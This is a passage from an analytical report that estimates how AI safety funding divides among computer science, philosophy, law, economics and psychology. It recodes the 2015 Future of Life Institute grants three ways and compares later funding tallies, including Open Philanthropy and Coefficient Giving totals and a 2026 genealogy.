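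We coded a project as computer science if it builds or analyses AI systems, even when its subject is ethics. That covers 18 of Farquhar's 21 technical grants. One of them is the $250,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for toy models and formal foundations, which another coder could reasonably call mathematics. The other grants needed more judgement:

- Three technical projects, at the University of Colorado and the nonprofit Theiss Research, build software from theories in psychology, linguistics or neuroscience. We split them evenly between computer science and psychology.
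- Harvard and Michigan projects on economic interactions among AI systems are half computer science and half economics. A Stanford project on tax policy in an automated economy is all economics.
- The New School project analyses both legal liability and concepts such as agency, so it is half law and half philosophy. An Oxford project on a code of ethics for AI researchers is philosophy.
- The Denver weapons project and Bostrom's centre are political science, because both study what governments and international bodies should do.
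- Three projects use forecasting, risk analysis or cost-effectiveness models that fit no single discipline on our list. We left them as unclear.
- The institute classed four grants as conferences and education. They count as having no academic discipline, whoever led them.

A Cornell project on how quickly AI could progress beyond human level uses computational complexity theory, which measures the resources needed to solve a problem. We coded it as computer science, although Farquhar had put it under strategy. The Duke project on moral judgement lists computer science, philosophy and psychology as its methods, and we assigned a third to each.

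### Coding the departments

We then ignored the summaries and coded each research grant by its lead investigator's department. The institute's 2016 profiles, written by Revathi Kumar, confirm the lead investigators' posts for eight of the 33 research grants. Those eight grants account for 43 percent of the programme's money. We took the other posts from general knowledge of the researchers' careers, so anyone repeating the exercise should check them against dated staff pages.

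Computer scientists led the three strategy projects at Harvard, Cornell and Michigan. David Parkes was area dean for computer science at Harvard, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher David Parkes* (2016). Bart Selman was a professor of computer science at Cornell. Michael Wellman was a professor of computer science and engineering at Michigan, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (2016). Their grants total $424,950, more than half of the strategy money outside Bostrom's centre, so treating "strategy" as "not computer science" would misclassify most of that money.

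Their departments still don't fully describe what Parkes and Wellman do. In Harvard University's *David Parkes*, Parkes calls himself "a computer scientist and part economist". His project applied mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a good joint result. Conn (2016), in *Training artificial intelligence to compromise*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose systems each have their own goal but must together make a safe turn. In testimony to the US Senate, Wellman (2023) described his doctorate in artificial intelligence and his career where AI and economics meet. Coding the two grants by department therefore moves $200,000 from economics to computer science.

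Vincent Conitzer held professorships in computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke (Kumar, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, 2016). If each field gets a third of the grant, classifying it by department and by summary gives the same result for two-thirds of it. The remaining third goes to economics under the department method and to psychology under the summary method. The team's work supports both classifications. The team trained an algorithm to predict people's moral ratings, surveyed people about letting computers guide military drones or assign donated kidneys, and used game theory to define ethical behaviour.

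Owain Evans's Oxford project on inferring human values is harder to classify. Farquhar coded it as technical, and its summary proposes algorithms that learn preferences from people's imperfect choices. Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016) lists Evans as a fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The department rule therefore counts his $227,212 grant as philosophy, although the work itself was machine learning. His training also suggests philosophy, but less clearly. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a doctorate in philosophy from MIT, with one supervisor in philosophy of science and another in machine learning.

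Bostrom's $1.5 million grant counts as philosophy by department, because a Future of Life Institute biography calls him a professor in the Faculty of Philosophy and the 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, lists his address there. But the grant paid for a joint centre with Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* quotes a member of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, as saying that the team would include computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts.

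### Following the papers

The programme page lists 43 publications. We count 34 in computing venues, mostly AI conferences and their workshops, and one in the general journal *Science*. The other eight are preprints, working papers, technical reports or entries with no venue. None appeared in a philosophy, law or economics journal.

A venue count makes this programme look almost entirely like computer science, even though nine of the 34 papers in computing venues have titles about ethics, morality, responsibility or legal liability. Peter Asaro presented the New School's work on liability at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Oxford's Paula Boddington discussed ethical codes at a workshop at another AI conference.

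The list has other problems. One technical report dates from 2013, two years before the grants. Open Philanthropy's 2017 update repeated the institute's figure of 43 peer-reviewed papers, which is too high if it refers to this list. The institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives a more cautious count of over 40 "academic publications". The page calls its list a selection, and it omits at least one relevant paper, Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. That paper lists Theiss Research, which received his $20,000 grant, as one of his affiliations. It draws on machine learning but also on moral psychology and emotion research, which neither the topic code "technical" nor the payee's name would suggest.

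Papers can also reflect what a researcher was already doing. After this programme, Open Philanthropy became more concerned that some proposals address AI safety in name only and in practice continue the applicants' other work. Papers from such projects are good evidence of the investigator's field but weak evidence of what the donor hoped to support.

We followed four grants to their listed papers, dividing each grant equally among them:

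| Grant | Summary | Department | Venues of listed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, $1,500,000 | political science | philosophy | one-third computer science, one-third political science, one-third no academic venue |
| Evans, $227,212 | computer science | philosophy | half computer science, half preprint |
| Conitzer, $200,000 | computer science, philosophy, psychology | computer science, economics, philosophy | computer science |
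| Wellman, $200,000 | computer science, economics | computer science | computer science |

Coding papers by venue can obscure a grantee's discipline, as Bostrom's centre shows. Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016) lists three papers. Bostrom's own, on whether AI developers should share their work openly, was a technical report from his institute. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which we count as political science, had accepted Toby Ord's paper on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb. Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau's paper, on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, appeared at a machine learning conference. Coding by venue therefore assigns a third of the centre's money to computer science and none to philosophy, although a philosopher leads the centre and it was set up to study policy.

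A list of talks can show audiences that a list of papers misses. Wellman's one listed paper, written with Uday Rajan, went to a workshop on AI ethics, a venue that doesn't show the work's connection to economics. But he also spoke about the work at Michigan's Center for Finance, Law, and Policy and at a law school conference on financial stability.

The four grants total $2,127,212, or just under a third of the programme. Computer science gets 18.5 percent of that money by summary, 12.5 percent by department and 47.6 percent by venue. Philosophy gets 3.1 percent by summary, 84.3 percent by department and nothing by venue. We chose these grants because they looked difficult, so the rest of the programme should show more agreement.

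### The shares under each method

The next table covers the whole programme. Its first two columns of figures are shares of the $6,704,830, but the last is a share of the 43 listed papers. Many grants have no listed paper, and the list doesn't always show which grant a paper came from.

| Discipline | Summary | Department | Venue (papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 53.5% | 48.9% | 79.1% |
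| Political science | 24.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Philosophy | 3.7% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Economics | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Psychology | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Law | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Other fields | 0% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| No academic discipline | 6.7% | 6.7% | not applicable |
| Unclear | 4.0% | 9.5% | 18.6% |

Computer science gets about half the money under both the summary and department methods, but the grants that make up that half differ considerably. Switching from summaries to departments removes $636,287 from computer science, mainly the money for MIRI, which has no departments, and for Evans. It adds $325,000 for the Harvard and Michigan projects and the Oxford code of ethics, which the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge led.

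The summary and the department give exactly the same answer for 18 of the 33 research grants, and partly overlap for four more. Three are unclear either way, and three have a usable summary but no department. The two methods contradict each other on the remaining five:

| Grant | By summary | By department | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's centre | political science | philosophy | $1,500,000 |
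| Evans, human values | computer science | philosophy | $227,212 |
| Wooldridge, code of ethics | philosophy | computer science | $125,000 |
| Asaro, liability | law and philosophy | media studies | $116,974 |
| Weller, AI agents that police others | computer science | engineering | $50,000 |

These five grants account for 30 percent of the money, and the grant to Bostrom's centre alone accounts for 22 percent. The disagreements in the last two rows matter less. Asaro taught in a school of media studies, and Adrian Weller was a machine learning researcher in Cambridge's engineering department, so these disagreements come from how universities arrange their departments. The rows for Evans and Wooldridge matter more for anyone interested in philosophy, because a department count includes Evans's machine learning project as philosophy and leaves out Wooldridge's project on ethics.

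### How much one grant moves philosophy's share

Philosophy's share by department depends mostly on Bostrom's grant. The table changes the treatment of that grant and leaves every other department code alone:

| Treatment of Bostrom's $1.5 million | Philosophy's share |
|---|---|
| All philosophy, following his faculty | 26.8% |
| Split evenly among computer science, mathematics, philosophy and policy | 10.0% |
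| All political science, following the summary | 4.4% |
| Left out of the portfolio | 5.6% |

The four-way split is a guess based on the University of Oxford's description of the team, which gives neither staff numbers nor a budget. It is still probably closer to how the centre spent the money than the first row, where everyone at the centre counts as a philosopher because the director was one.

The centre's later work fits political science better. Its main research programme became the Governance of AI Program, the forerunner of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which McAleese's headcount includes. Kumar's profile describes the programme's work on China's AI strategy and on relations between companies and governments. A coder in 2015 could not have known this. It is also weak evidence about how the centre spent the original $1.5 million, because the programme may later have had other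 funders.

Counting grants instead of dollars removes most of the disagreement. Philosophy accounts for 5.0 percent of grants when they are classified by summary and 6.3 percent when they are classified by department, but its share of the money is seven times as large by department as by summary.

### Comparing this programme with later portfolios

The programme is too small and too old to show how much of today's money goes to each discipline. Its mix of disciplines also reflects what the Future of Life Institute asked for. In its call for proposals, the *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the institute expected to spend roughly 50 percent on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education. When grants are classified by their summaries, computer science received 53.5 percent, political science 24.4 percent, law, philosophy and economics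 8.7 percent, and conferences and education 6.7 percent. The call also reserved its large centre grants for AI policy, so it is no surprise that the biggest award went there.

The computer science funded in 2015 was different from what is funded now. Open Philanthropy thought that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was somewhat under-represented, perhaps because small budgets discouraged some strong applicants. Reviewers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy noted that it would expect a single graduate student to cost more than that. Current technical grants can pay for whole laboratories and large amounts of computing power, so the 2015 share for computer science is a poor guide to the current share.

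The methods would probably perform worse on newer grants. The institute listed 29 of the 37 grants, worth 86 percent of the money, under a university, and applicants had to write an abstract and a summary for laypeople. Even so, coding by department left the discipline unclear for 9.5 percent of the money. Most grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round have neither a department to look up nor a summary to read, and many will never lead to a conference paper.

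A single large grant could similarly distort a newer tally. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution equals about 16 percent of what the funder expected to commit in 2026, not far below the 22 percent that Bostrom's centre accounts for here. A coder should ask the grantee for a budget or staff list before coding a grant that large. In the 2015 programme, asking Bostrom's centre for either would have clarified philosophy's share more than recoding the other 36 grants.

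## What shares do existing tallies report?

Several people have tallied AI safety funding, but no published tally appears to sort the money by academic discipline. The existing ones sort it by topic, activity or cause, and some mix these in a single list. We can infer disciplines from them only by working out which kinds of researcher each category could include, and this can change over time, even for a familiar label such as "technical".

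### The whole field in 2016

Sebastian Farquhar's spreadsheet, which supplied the topic codes for the 2015 grants, also covers the rest of the field. In the article that goes with it, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Farquhar estimated that spending grew from $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.56 million in 2016. He categorised the Future of Life Institute's grants from their abstracts and other projects from their websites. Adding up his rows gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

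| Category | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Share of 2016 | Share without company teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 | 71.1% | 61.7% |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 22.9% | 30.4% |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| AI ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.54 | | |

The 2016 rows add up to slightly less than Farquhar's total, probably because of rounding.

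The last column leaves out the safety teams at Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, which Farquhar classed as industry. They account for $1.6 million, about a quarter of the 2016 money, and most of it was not philanthropic, though OpenAI was still a nonprofit at the time. The amounts are also very rough because Farquhar had no budgets for these teams. He estimated how much time their researchers spent on safety and assumed each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. He warned that under this method, someone who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, even if their work stayed the same.

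The 71 percent includes work outside machine learning. The largest row is MIRI's $1.75 million budget, which Farquhar put under the subfield "logic". He noted that MIRI's research agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning. If we count that row as mathematics, mathematics gets 27 percent of the 2016 money and the rest of technical safety gets 44 percent. Another coder could classify the row as theoretical computer science. In 2014, all the technical money in the tally was MIRI's.

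"Strategy" is no easier to translate into disciplines. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the joint centre it ran with Cambridge account for $1.2 million of the $1.5 million, and the joint centre can count as philosophy or political science, as noted above. Only one strategy row, a Yale group on the global politics of AI, has a discipline as its subfield ("international relations"). Farquhar marked the group's 2016 budget of $20,000 as a guess.

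The tally's scope also affects which disciplines appear. Farquhar included organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the risk that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. He left out near-term AI policy work and mainstream computer science on checking and auditing software. Those limits would usually exclude a lawyer studying liability for the AI systems of 2016, so the lack of a legal category doesn't show that nobody funded legal research.

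These shares are now mainly of historical interest. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 is about 150 times Farquhar's total for the entire field in 2016.

### Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024

In October 2024, Tom Barnes tallied Open Philanthropy's technical grants in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. He downloaded the funder's grant list, kept the rows under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and separated policy grants from the rest. He then gave each non-policy grant a focus area, such as interpretability or field-building, relying in most cases on the grant's name alone. He said that the exercise took a few hours and that there were definitely errors.

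Barnes found $28 million in technical grants for 2024, of which 68 percent went to evaluations and benchmarks (tests of what AI models can do). Most of these grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Funding for all other technical work was $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a fall of 83 percent in two years. The projection is about what one would get by scaling ten months of grants up to a full year.

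Barnes also divided the grants by purpose. "Direct" grants paid for research meant to make AI systems safer now, such as interpretability, while "investment" grants paid for training, forecasting or evaluations that were supposed to help later. Most of the money went to investment grants. He concluded that very few of the grants focused directly on making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe. He worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had emerged without preventing anyone from building them.

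A grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's technical safety team agreed with most of the analysis but disputed the total and the value of evaluations. The grantmaker said the $28 million was a "modest underestimate" and not comparable with the figures for 2022 and 2023, because two months of the year remained and the website did not yet list some approved grants. On evaluations, the grantmaker argued that clear evidence of what models can do might persuade people to adopt safeguards that take time and money. A more accurate tally wouldn't settle this second disagreement, which is about how safety research leads to action.

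Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million as the technical total for 2024, $18 million more than Barnes could see. His evaluation grants come to about $19 million, so evaluations' share for the full year was between about 41 percent, if none of the missing $18 million paid for them, and about 80 percent, if all of it did. Funding for other technical work was between $9 million and $27 million, 57 to 86 percent less than in 2022. Barnes was probably right that this funding fell sharply, but his 68 percent figure for evaluations could be far from their share for the full year. The two totals may also define technical work differently.

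One reader also pointed out that Barnes's filter left out a separate capacity-building programme, through which Open Philanthropy paid for much of its technical field-building. Including that programme's grants would raise the share for training and lower the share for evaluations.

Barnes's first step, setting aside policy grants, affects the disciplinary breakdown most because it removes most of the law and political science before the percentages are calculated. The remaining categories mostly divide computer science into topics, so evaluations could rise from 10 to 68 percent of the money while computer science's share hardly changed. Evaluation grants also don't always go entirely to computer scientists. For example, a test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus needs biologists to write and check the questions, and someone classifying the grant by its name alone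 would miss them.

### The 2025 call for technical proposals

In early 2025, a few months after Barnes's analysis, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants could request anything from AI model credits to seed money for a new research organisation.

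The call covered much more than evaluations. Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants describes 21 research areas. Several involve looking inside models, including monitoring their internal activity, finding how they represent concepts, and building small "toy" models that are easier to study. Others concern whether models can hide dangerous behaviour and how they learn to exploit mistakes in human oversight.

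Coefficient Giving says the call helped its technical safety funding more than triple in a year, to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. It has not broken down the total by research area, but the decline that Barnes described had probably reversed. Spending outside evaluations would have stayed below the 2022 level of $62.1 million only if evaluations had taken more than 60 percent of the 2025 money. They may have taken that much in 2024, but this seems unlikely for 2025 because the call covered so many other subjects.

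Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building combined. If those totals include the technical safety figures above, as the descriptions suggest, technical safety rose from about 27 to 45 percent of the combined total in one year. The totals exclude AI policy, so these are not shares of the organisation's total AI spending.

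A few of the research areas suit people from outside machine learning. One is work toward more conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, which a philosopher could do. Another, which might attract mathematicians or statisticians, is the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a trained model to one solution when several would fit its data equally well. Both count as technical safety in the $157 million.

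### The genealogy of 2026

A much broader tally appeared on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, as part of a genealogy of AI safety that traces how its research topics grew, merged or faded. Its author collected 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as the founding of organisations, major papers and grants. The funding part has 79 entries worth $763.6 million:

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
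| Field-building | $326.1M | 42.7% |
| Evaluations | $96.7M | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | $1.04M | 0.1% |
| All other topics | $256.2M | 33.5% |
| No single topic | $83.6M | 10.9% |

Only a little over half of this money is philanthropic:

| Type of funder | Amount | Share | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | $415.4M | 54.4% | Open Philanthropy, $176.8M; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $144.0M |
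| Government | $339.0M | 44.4% | UK AI Security Institute, $159.0M; ARIA, a British research agency, $74.0M |
| Corporate | $9.2M | 1.2% | AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |

The government entries strongly affect the shares by topic. The author put the British government's original £100 million AI taskforce, worth about $125 million, under field-building. Without it, field-building falls to $201 million. Philanthropists gave at most that much to field-building, which would be 48 percent of their money.

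The share for evaluations changes even more, from 12.7 percent of all the money in the genealogy to 2.8 percent of the philanthropic money. The category includes the entire announced budgets of new government bodies, such as Canada's AI safety institute ($36.5 million over five years) and Australia's ($19.7 million over four). Only $11.5 million of the category's $96.7 million is philanthropic, with $10 million from Schmidt Sciences and $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

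Even the philanthropic figure is almost certainly too low. Barnes found about $19 million of evaluation grants from Open Philanthropy in the first ten months of 2024, more than twelve times what the genealogy lists for that funder in all years. The figure is low because the genealogy has only 79 entries for the whole field, about a third of the number of grants Coefficient Giving made in 2025 alone, so it has to leave out most grants or combine them. The sum for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, comes from annual totals for 2020 to 2025 that also include biosecurity and other causes.

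The same problem weakens one of the genealogy's main findings, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The genealogy records $339 million of government money. Coefficient Giving, a single philanthropic funder, committed $519 million to three areas of AI safety for 2024 and 2025 alone. The genealogy probably misses some government spending too, but a list with gaps this large can't show which source was bigger.

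For governance, the author reported annual funding of $0.4 million in 2018, $1.5 million in 2020, $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. The 46-fold increase is so large partly because the 2018 figure is so small. The series has no figure for 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Unless the author spread that grant over five years, including it would make the series spike in 2019 and then drop sharply, instead of rising steadily. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023 by the same method. Neither figure corresponds to a single discipline, since governance, for example, covers several fields as well as advocacy.

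The genealogy comes closest to a claim about disciplines when it describes a shift from philosophy to empirical work. Its evidence is that "foundations and strategy" fell from 67 percent of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6 percent in 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. But the first period contains only nine events, six of them in "foundations and strategy". That category also combines broad reasoning about humanity's future with forecasting, the mathematics of ideal agents, and methods for teaching AI systems human values. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have all worked on these topics. The author warned that event counts reflect how much someone recorded, and recent years had been searched far more thoroughly. The shift towards experiments on real models is well supported by other evidence, including the growth in conference papers, but these percentages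 don't show that philosophy's share of the money fell.

### Did interpretability receive only $1 million?

The genealogy's most surprising figure is the $1.04 million for interpretability, which can't be all the money spent on the topic. Interpretability is one of the largest areas of technical safety, with 122 people in McAleese's 2025 headcount. Paying the 82 who aren't at Anthropic $100,000 each would cost $8.2 million a year, about eight times what the genealogy shows for interpretability over its whole period. Some of them probably work for companies that philanthropists don't fund, but about ten philanthropically funded salaries at that level would use up the $1.04 million in a year.

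Most of the missing money is probably in grants with other labels, such as those to Redwood Research. The genealogy lists $25.4 million for Redwood from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, and $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund. It classifies Redwood as an organisation for AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers. But according to the genealogy, Redwood had a formal control agenda only by 2023, and $26.7 million of the $32.0 million total dates from 2021 and 2022, so much of that money must have paid for other work. If a tenth of the $32.0 million went to interpretability, the total for that topic would quadruple.

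General support hides topics in the same way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the research organisation secured this sum during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and planned to spend it on both research and field-building. A coder who has to choose one topic might put the whole sum under field-building or leave it without a topic. If only 4 percent of it paid for interpretability, that would still be more than $1.2 million.

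Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding makes the figure even harder to believe. The organisation spent $157 million on technical safety that year, after a funding call in which several of the 21 research areas were about interpretability. The genealogy's total for interpretability is less than 1 percent of that amount. Nobody outside the organisation can say how much the interpretability areas received, but it would be odd if they received almost nothing.

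The grant total also excludes venture capital, which the author listed separately because investors expect a return. That list includes $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability company, which is 48 times the $1.04 million in grants for interpretability. Leaving out such investments is correct in a tally of philanthropy, but it means the grant figure greatly understates the money available for interpretability.

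The number may still be accurate as a sum of the entries whose main topic is interpretability, but it is best treated as a lower limit. Newer grants will also take time to appear in any list. For instance, Schmidt Sciences closed a call for interpretability proposals in May 2026 and had announced no recipients by November, according to Manifund.

### Comparing money with arXiv papers

The author of the genealogy also compared each topic's funding with the number of papers about it on arXiv. The comparison starts from the average number of papers per dollar across the field. Suppose the average is 10 papers for every $1 million. A topic with $2 million would be expected to have 20 papers, so one with 80 papers has four times the expected number. In general, if topic *t* has *Pₜ* papers and *Mₜ* dollars, and *P* and *M* are the totals for the field, then

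ratio for *t* = *Pₜ* ÷ (*Mₜ* × (*P* ÷ *M*))

A ratio above 1 means a topic has more papers than expected from its funding, and a ratio below 1 means it has fewer. The genealogy's chart shows the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so each step to the right represents a doubling of the ratio.

Interpretability had the highest ratio, about 36.9. The author took this as a sign that research on the topic had far outpaced its funding. Governance, agent foundations and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check) had ratios below 1.

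The interpretability ratio depends heavily on its denominator, the doubtful $1.04 million. If another $1.04 million recorded under other topics had really paid for interpretability, the ratio would halve. If the true amount were $38.4 million, the ratio would be 1, since the field's totals would stay the same. Reclassifying about $37 million of the $763.6 million total would therefore eliminate the most striking gap in the genealogy. The amounts for Redwood and FAR.AI show how easily general support could hide part of that sum.

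The number of papers is uncertain too. The author first searched for "interpretability" alone, which returned huge numbers of ordinary machine learning papers. Narrower search terms cut the count severalfold, to 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. Because some papers match several topics, the author also ran a combined search that counts each safety paper once, and it found 351 papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025.

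Conference papers provide a partial check on these searches. In 2025, interpretability made up about a third of the safety papers in Silva's conference collection. In the arXiv searches, interpretability papers equal about 17 percent of the combined total. The definitions of safety differ between the two collections, but in both, interpretability's share is more than a hundred times its share of the genealogy's grant money.

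A topic can have a high ratio without philanthropists having neglected it, because companies and universities pay for many of the papers and some topics grow when industry adopts them. Searches for reinforcement learning from human feedback (training language models on people's judgements) and related techniques found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The genealogy attributes this growth to the method becoming standard practice for commercial models. A donor deciding where to give would need to know which interpretability projects lack money, which the ratio doesn't measure.

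The low ratios are misleading for a different reason. Like the conference counts, arXiv misses much of the work in law, political science and philosophy, as well as the agent foundations research that appears on forums. A governance grant could therefore produce a lot of research and still have a low ratio. The comparison partly measures whether a topic's researchers publish the way computer scientists do.

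### Newer counts

The most careful tally of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants is *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which covers 89 organisations and $34.2 million from the round before the fund's latest. Its author looked briefly at each organisation's website and assigned it one or two causes, using only work from the previous two years because several grantees had recently moved into AI.

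The tally deals sensibly with organisations that do more than one kind of work. The minimum for a cause includes only organisations that clearly work mainly in that area, while the maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that does some work there. The best guess is halfway between the two:

| Cause | Minimum | Best guess | Maximum | Best guess as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2M | $29.4M | $30.6M | 85.9% |
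| Biosecurity | $2.3M | $2.6M | $2.9M | 7.5% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.16M | $0.29M | 0.5% |
| Various | $1.3M | $2.1M | $2.9M | 6.2% |

AI's share is between 82 and 89 percent. The range is narrow because few of the organisations work on both AI and something else. The halfway figure has no special justification, but readers can ignore it and use the limits of the range.

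The same method would work for disciplines, which the tally combines in a single AI category. For law, a coder could count only the grants that clearly belong to it for the minimum, then add every grant that might include legal research for the maximum. This range would probably be much wider than the one for AI, because general support to a policy organisation could pay for a lot of legal research or none. A wide range would at least show readers how little they can learn from the records.

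Manifund's *Trace* is the obvious starting point for a larger count, because it has far more entries than the genealogy and tags them by subject. But its lump estimates for some funders can't be sorted by subject. Manifund says *Trace* attributes $47 million to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and itemises only 9 percent of it.

All these tallies also predate the largest grants. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving named four recent awards that together exceed $308 million: $68 million for Epoch AI, and the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and the mathematicians' institute described earlier. The genealogy counts $176.8 million from the same funder over its whole period, so adding these four grants would change its shares substantially.

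The Epoch grant shows how a tally by topic can hide a discipline. Epoch AI plans to use the money to expand its benchmarks and data and to start new programmes on the economics of AI. Barnes's categories would probably put the grant under forecasting and evaluations, along with projects that employ no economists. If a fifth of the money went to economics research, that would be $13.6 million, twice what Farquhar estimated for the entire AI safety field in 2016, but the tally would not count any of it as economics.

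### The tallies side by side

| Tally | Money covered | Categories | Largest category | Main obstacle to reading it by discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | $6.56M spent in 2016 | topics and activities | technical safety, 71% | "technical" includes a large budget for logic |
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | $28M from one funder, January to October 2024 | topics | evaluations, 68% | leaves out policy grants |
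| Coefficient Giving's own totals | $351M committed in 2025 | programme areas | technical safety, 45% if counted within the total | no figures by field |
| 2026 genealogy | $763.6M to mid-2026 | topics and activities | field-building, 43% | few entries, and 44% is government money |
| *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* | $34.2M from one fund in 2025 | causes | AI, 86% | AI is not divided further |

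We can't average these percentages or join them into a trend. The 71 percent "technical" share for 2016 covers the whole field, while the 45 percent share for 2025 covers three of one funder's programmes, so the difference doesn't show a move away from computer science. Field-building money pays for training, but it may also employ computer scientists as teachers and mentors.

Technical safety gets more than strategy or governance in both sources that compare them, by three to one in Farquhar's figures for 2016 and by about four to three in the genealogy's for 2023. Field-building has also become a major expense. Outreach and rationality training, the nearest equivalents in Farquhar's figures, made up just over 3 percent in 2016. Field-building accounts for 43 percent in the genealogy, even though many of the funder's smaller training grants are probably missing from that category.

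A few large items also determine most of the shares. MIRI and Google DeepMind account for 42 percent of Farquhar's 2016 total. One call for proposals produced most of the evaluation grants that Barnes found, and a single British taskforce makes up 16 percent of the genealogy. Relabeling any one of these would change the results more than relabeling dozens of small grants.

Computer science very probably receives more of the research money than any other discipline, because technical safety has a large share of funding in every tally that measures it, and most technical safety researchers now use machine learning methods. Computer science's exact share is much less certain, because it depends on how much general support and field-building money pays for research. The shares of smaller disciplines are even harder to estimate from the tallies, because none has a category for law, economics or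 psychology.

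## How much goes to philosophy, law, economics and psychology?

In a sample of Open Philanthropy's grants from the first half of 2025, philosophy, law, economics and psychology together received between 2.6 and 44 percent of the money. The sample contains 55 database entries totalling $110.3 million. The range is wide because only two entries clearly belong to one of these fields, while much more money went to organisations that could employ people from all four.

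Broad tallies don't give even a range for the share that goes to these four disciplines. They may count a lawyer's research on AI treaties as "governance", a philosopher's essay as "strategy" or "theory", and an economics course as field-building. General support grants can fund all three kinds of work without the tally showing it. The closest to a separate figure is the 2.6 percent for AI ethics in Farquhar's 2016 tally, but that may include work by computer scientists.

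### The fields inside one governance list

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from 2020, lists 37 grants that the funder made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. No discipline appears in any of the 37 rows. Some rows do include researchers' names, and their careers point to several fields:

| Recipient in the list | Researcher | Field |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Edward Parson and Richard Re | law |
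| Yale University | Allan Dafoe | political science |
| George Mason University | Robin Hanson | economics |
| MIT | Neil Thompson | economics and computer science |
| RAND | Andrew Lohn | engineering |

We supplied the fields in this table, and those of other researchers below, from general knowledge of their careers.

Other grants on the list went to security think tanks, a careers charity, a digital rights group and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy defined AI governance broadly, to include both research and efforts to influence governments and companies.

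Shortening a recipient's name in a list of grants can hide the field. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, the 2017 grant to UCLA was worth $1,536,222 and paid for a fellowship, research and meetings. The recipient's full name identifies the field as law, but the 2020 list gives only "UCLA". Open Philanthropy's later call for governance proposals included law as one of six areas, alongside others such as technical AI governance and threat modelling, so a tally that used the call as its category would combine law with the other five.

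For the 2020 list, Open Philanthropy also estimated how much of each grant supported governance: more than 90 percent for 22 grants, between 35 and 90 percent for four, and less than 35 percent for 11. It called these figures guesses, but similar guesses for law or economics would be very useful, because outsiders currently have to allow for any share of a general support grant, from none to all, going to those fields.

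### Rules for the lower and upper bounds

The bounds use the minimum-and-maximum method from the Survival and Flourishing Fund tally. A field's lower bound counts only entries, for research or teaching, whose description or recipient identifies the field. Its upper bound adds the full amount of every mixed entry that might pay for such work. If *N* is the money from the first group, *M* the money from the second and *T* the total for the sample, the field's share lies between

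*N* ÷ *T* and (*N* + *M*) ÷ *T*

We treated a grant as mixed if it supported policy research, an open research fellowship or an organisation that does either. We left out advocacy, conferences and training courses with no stated field, which belong under "no academic discipline". We also left out projects described only as technical AI safety or "AI safety research".

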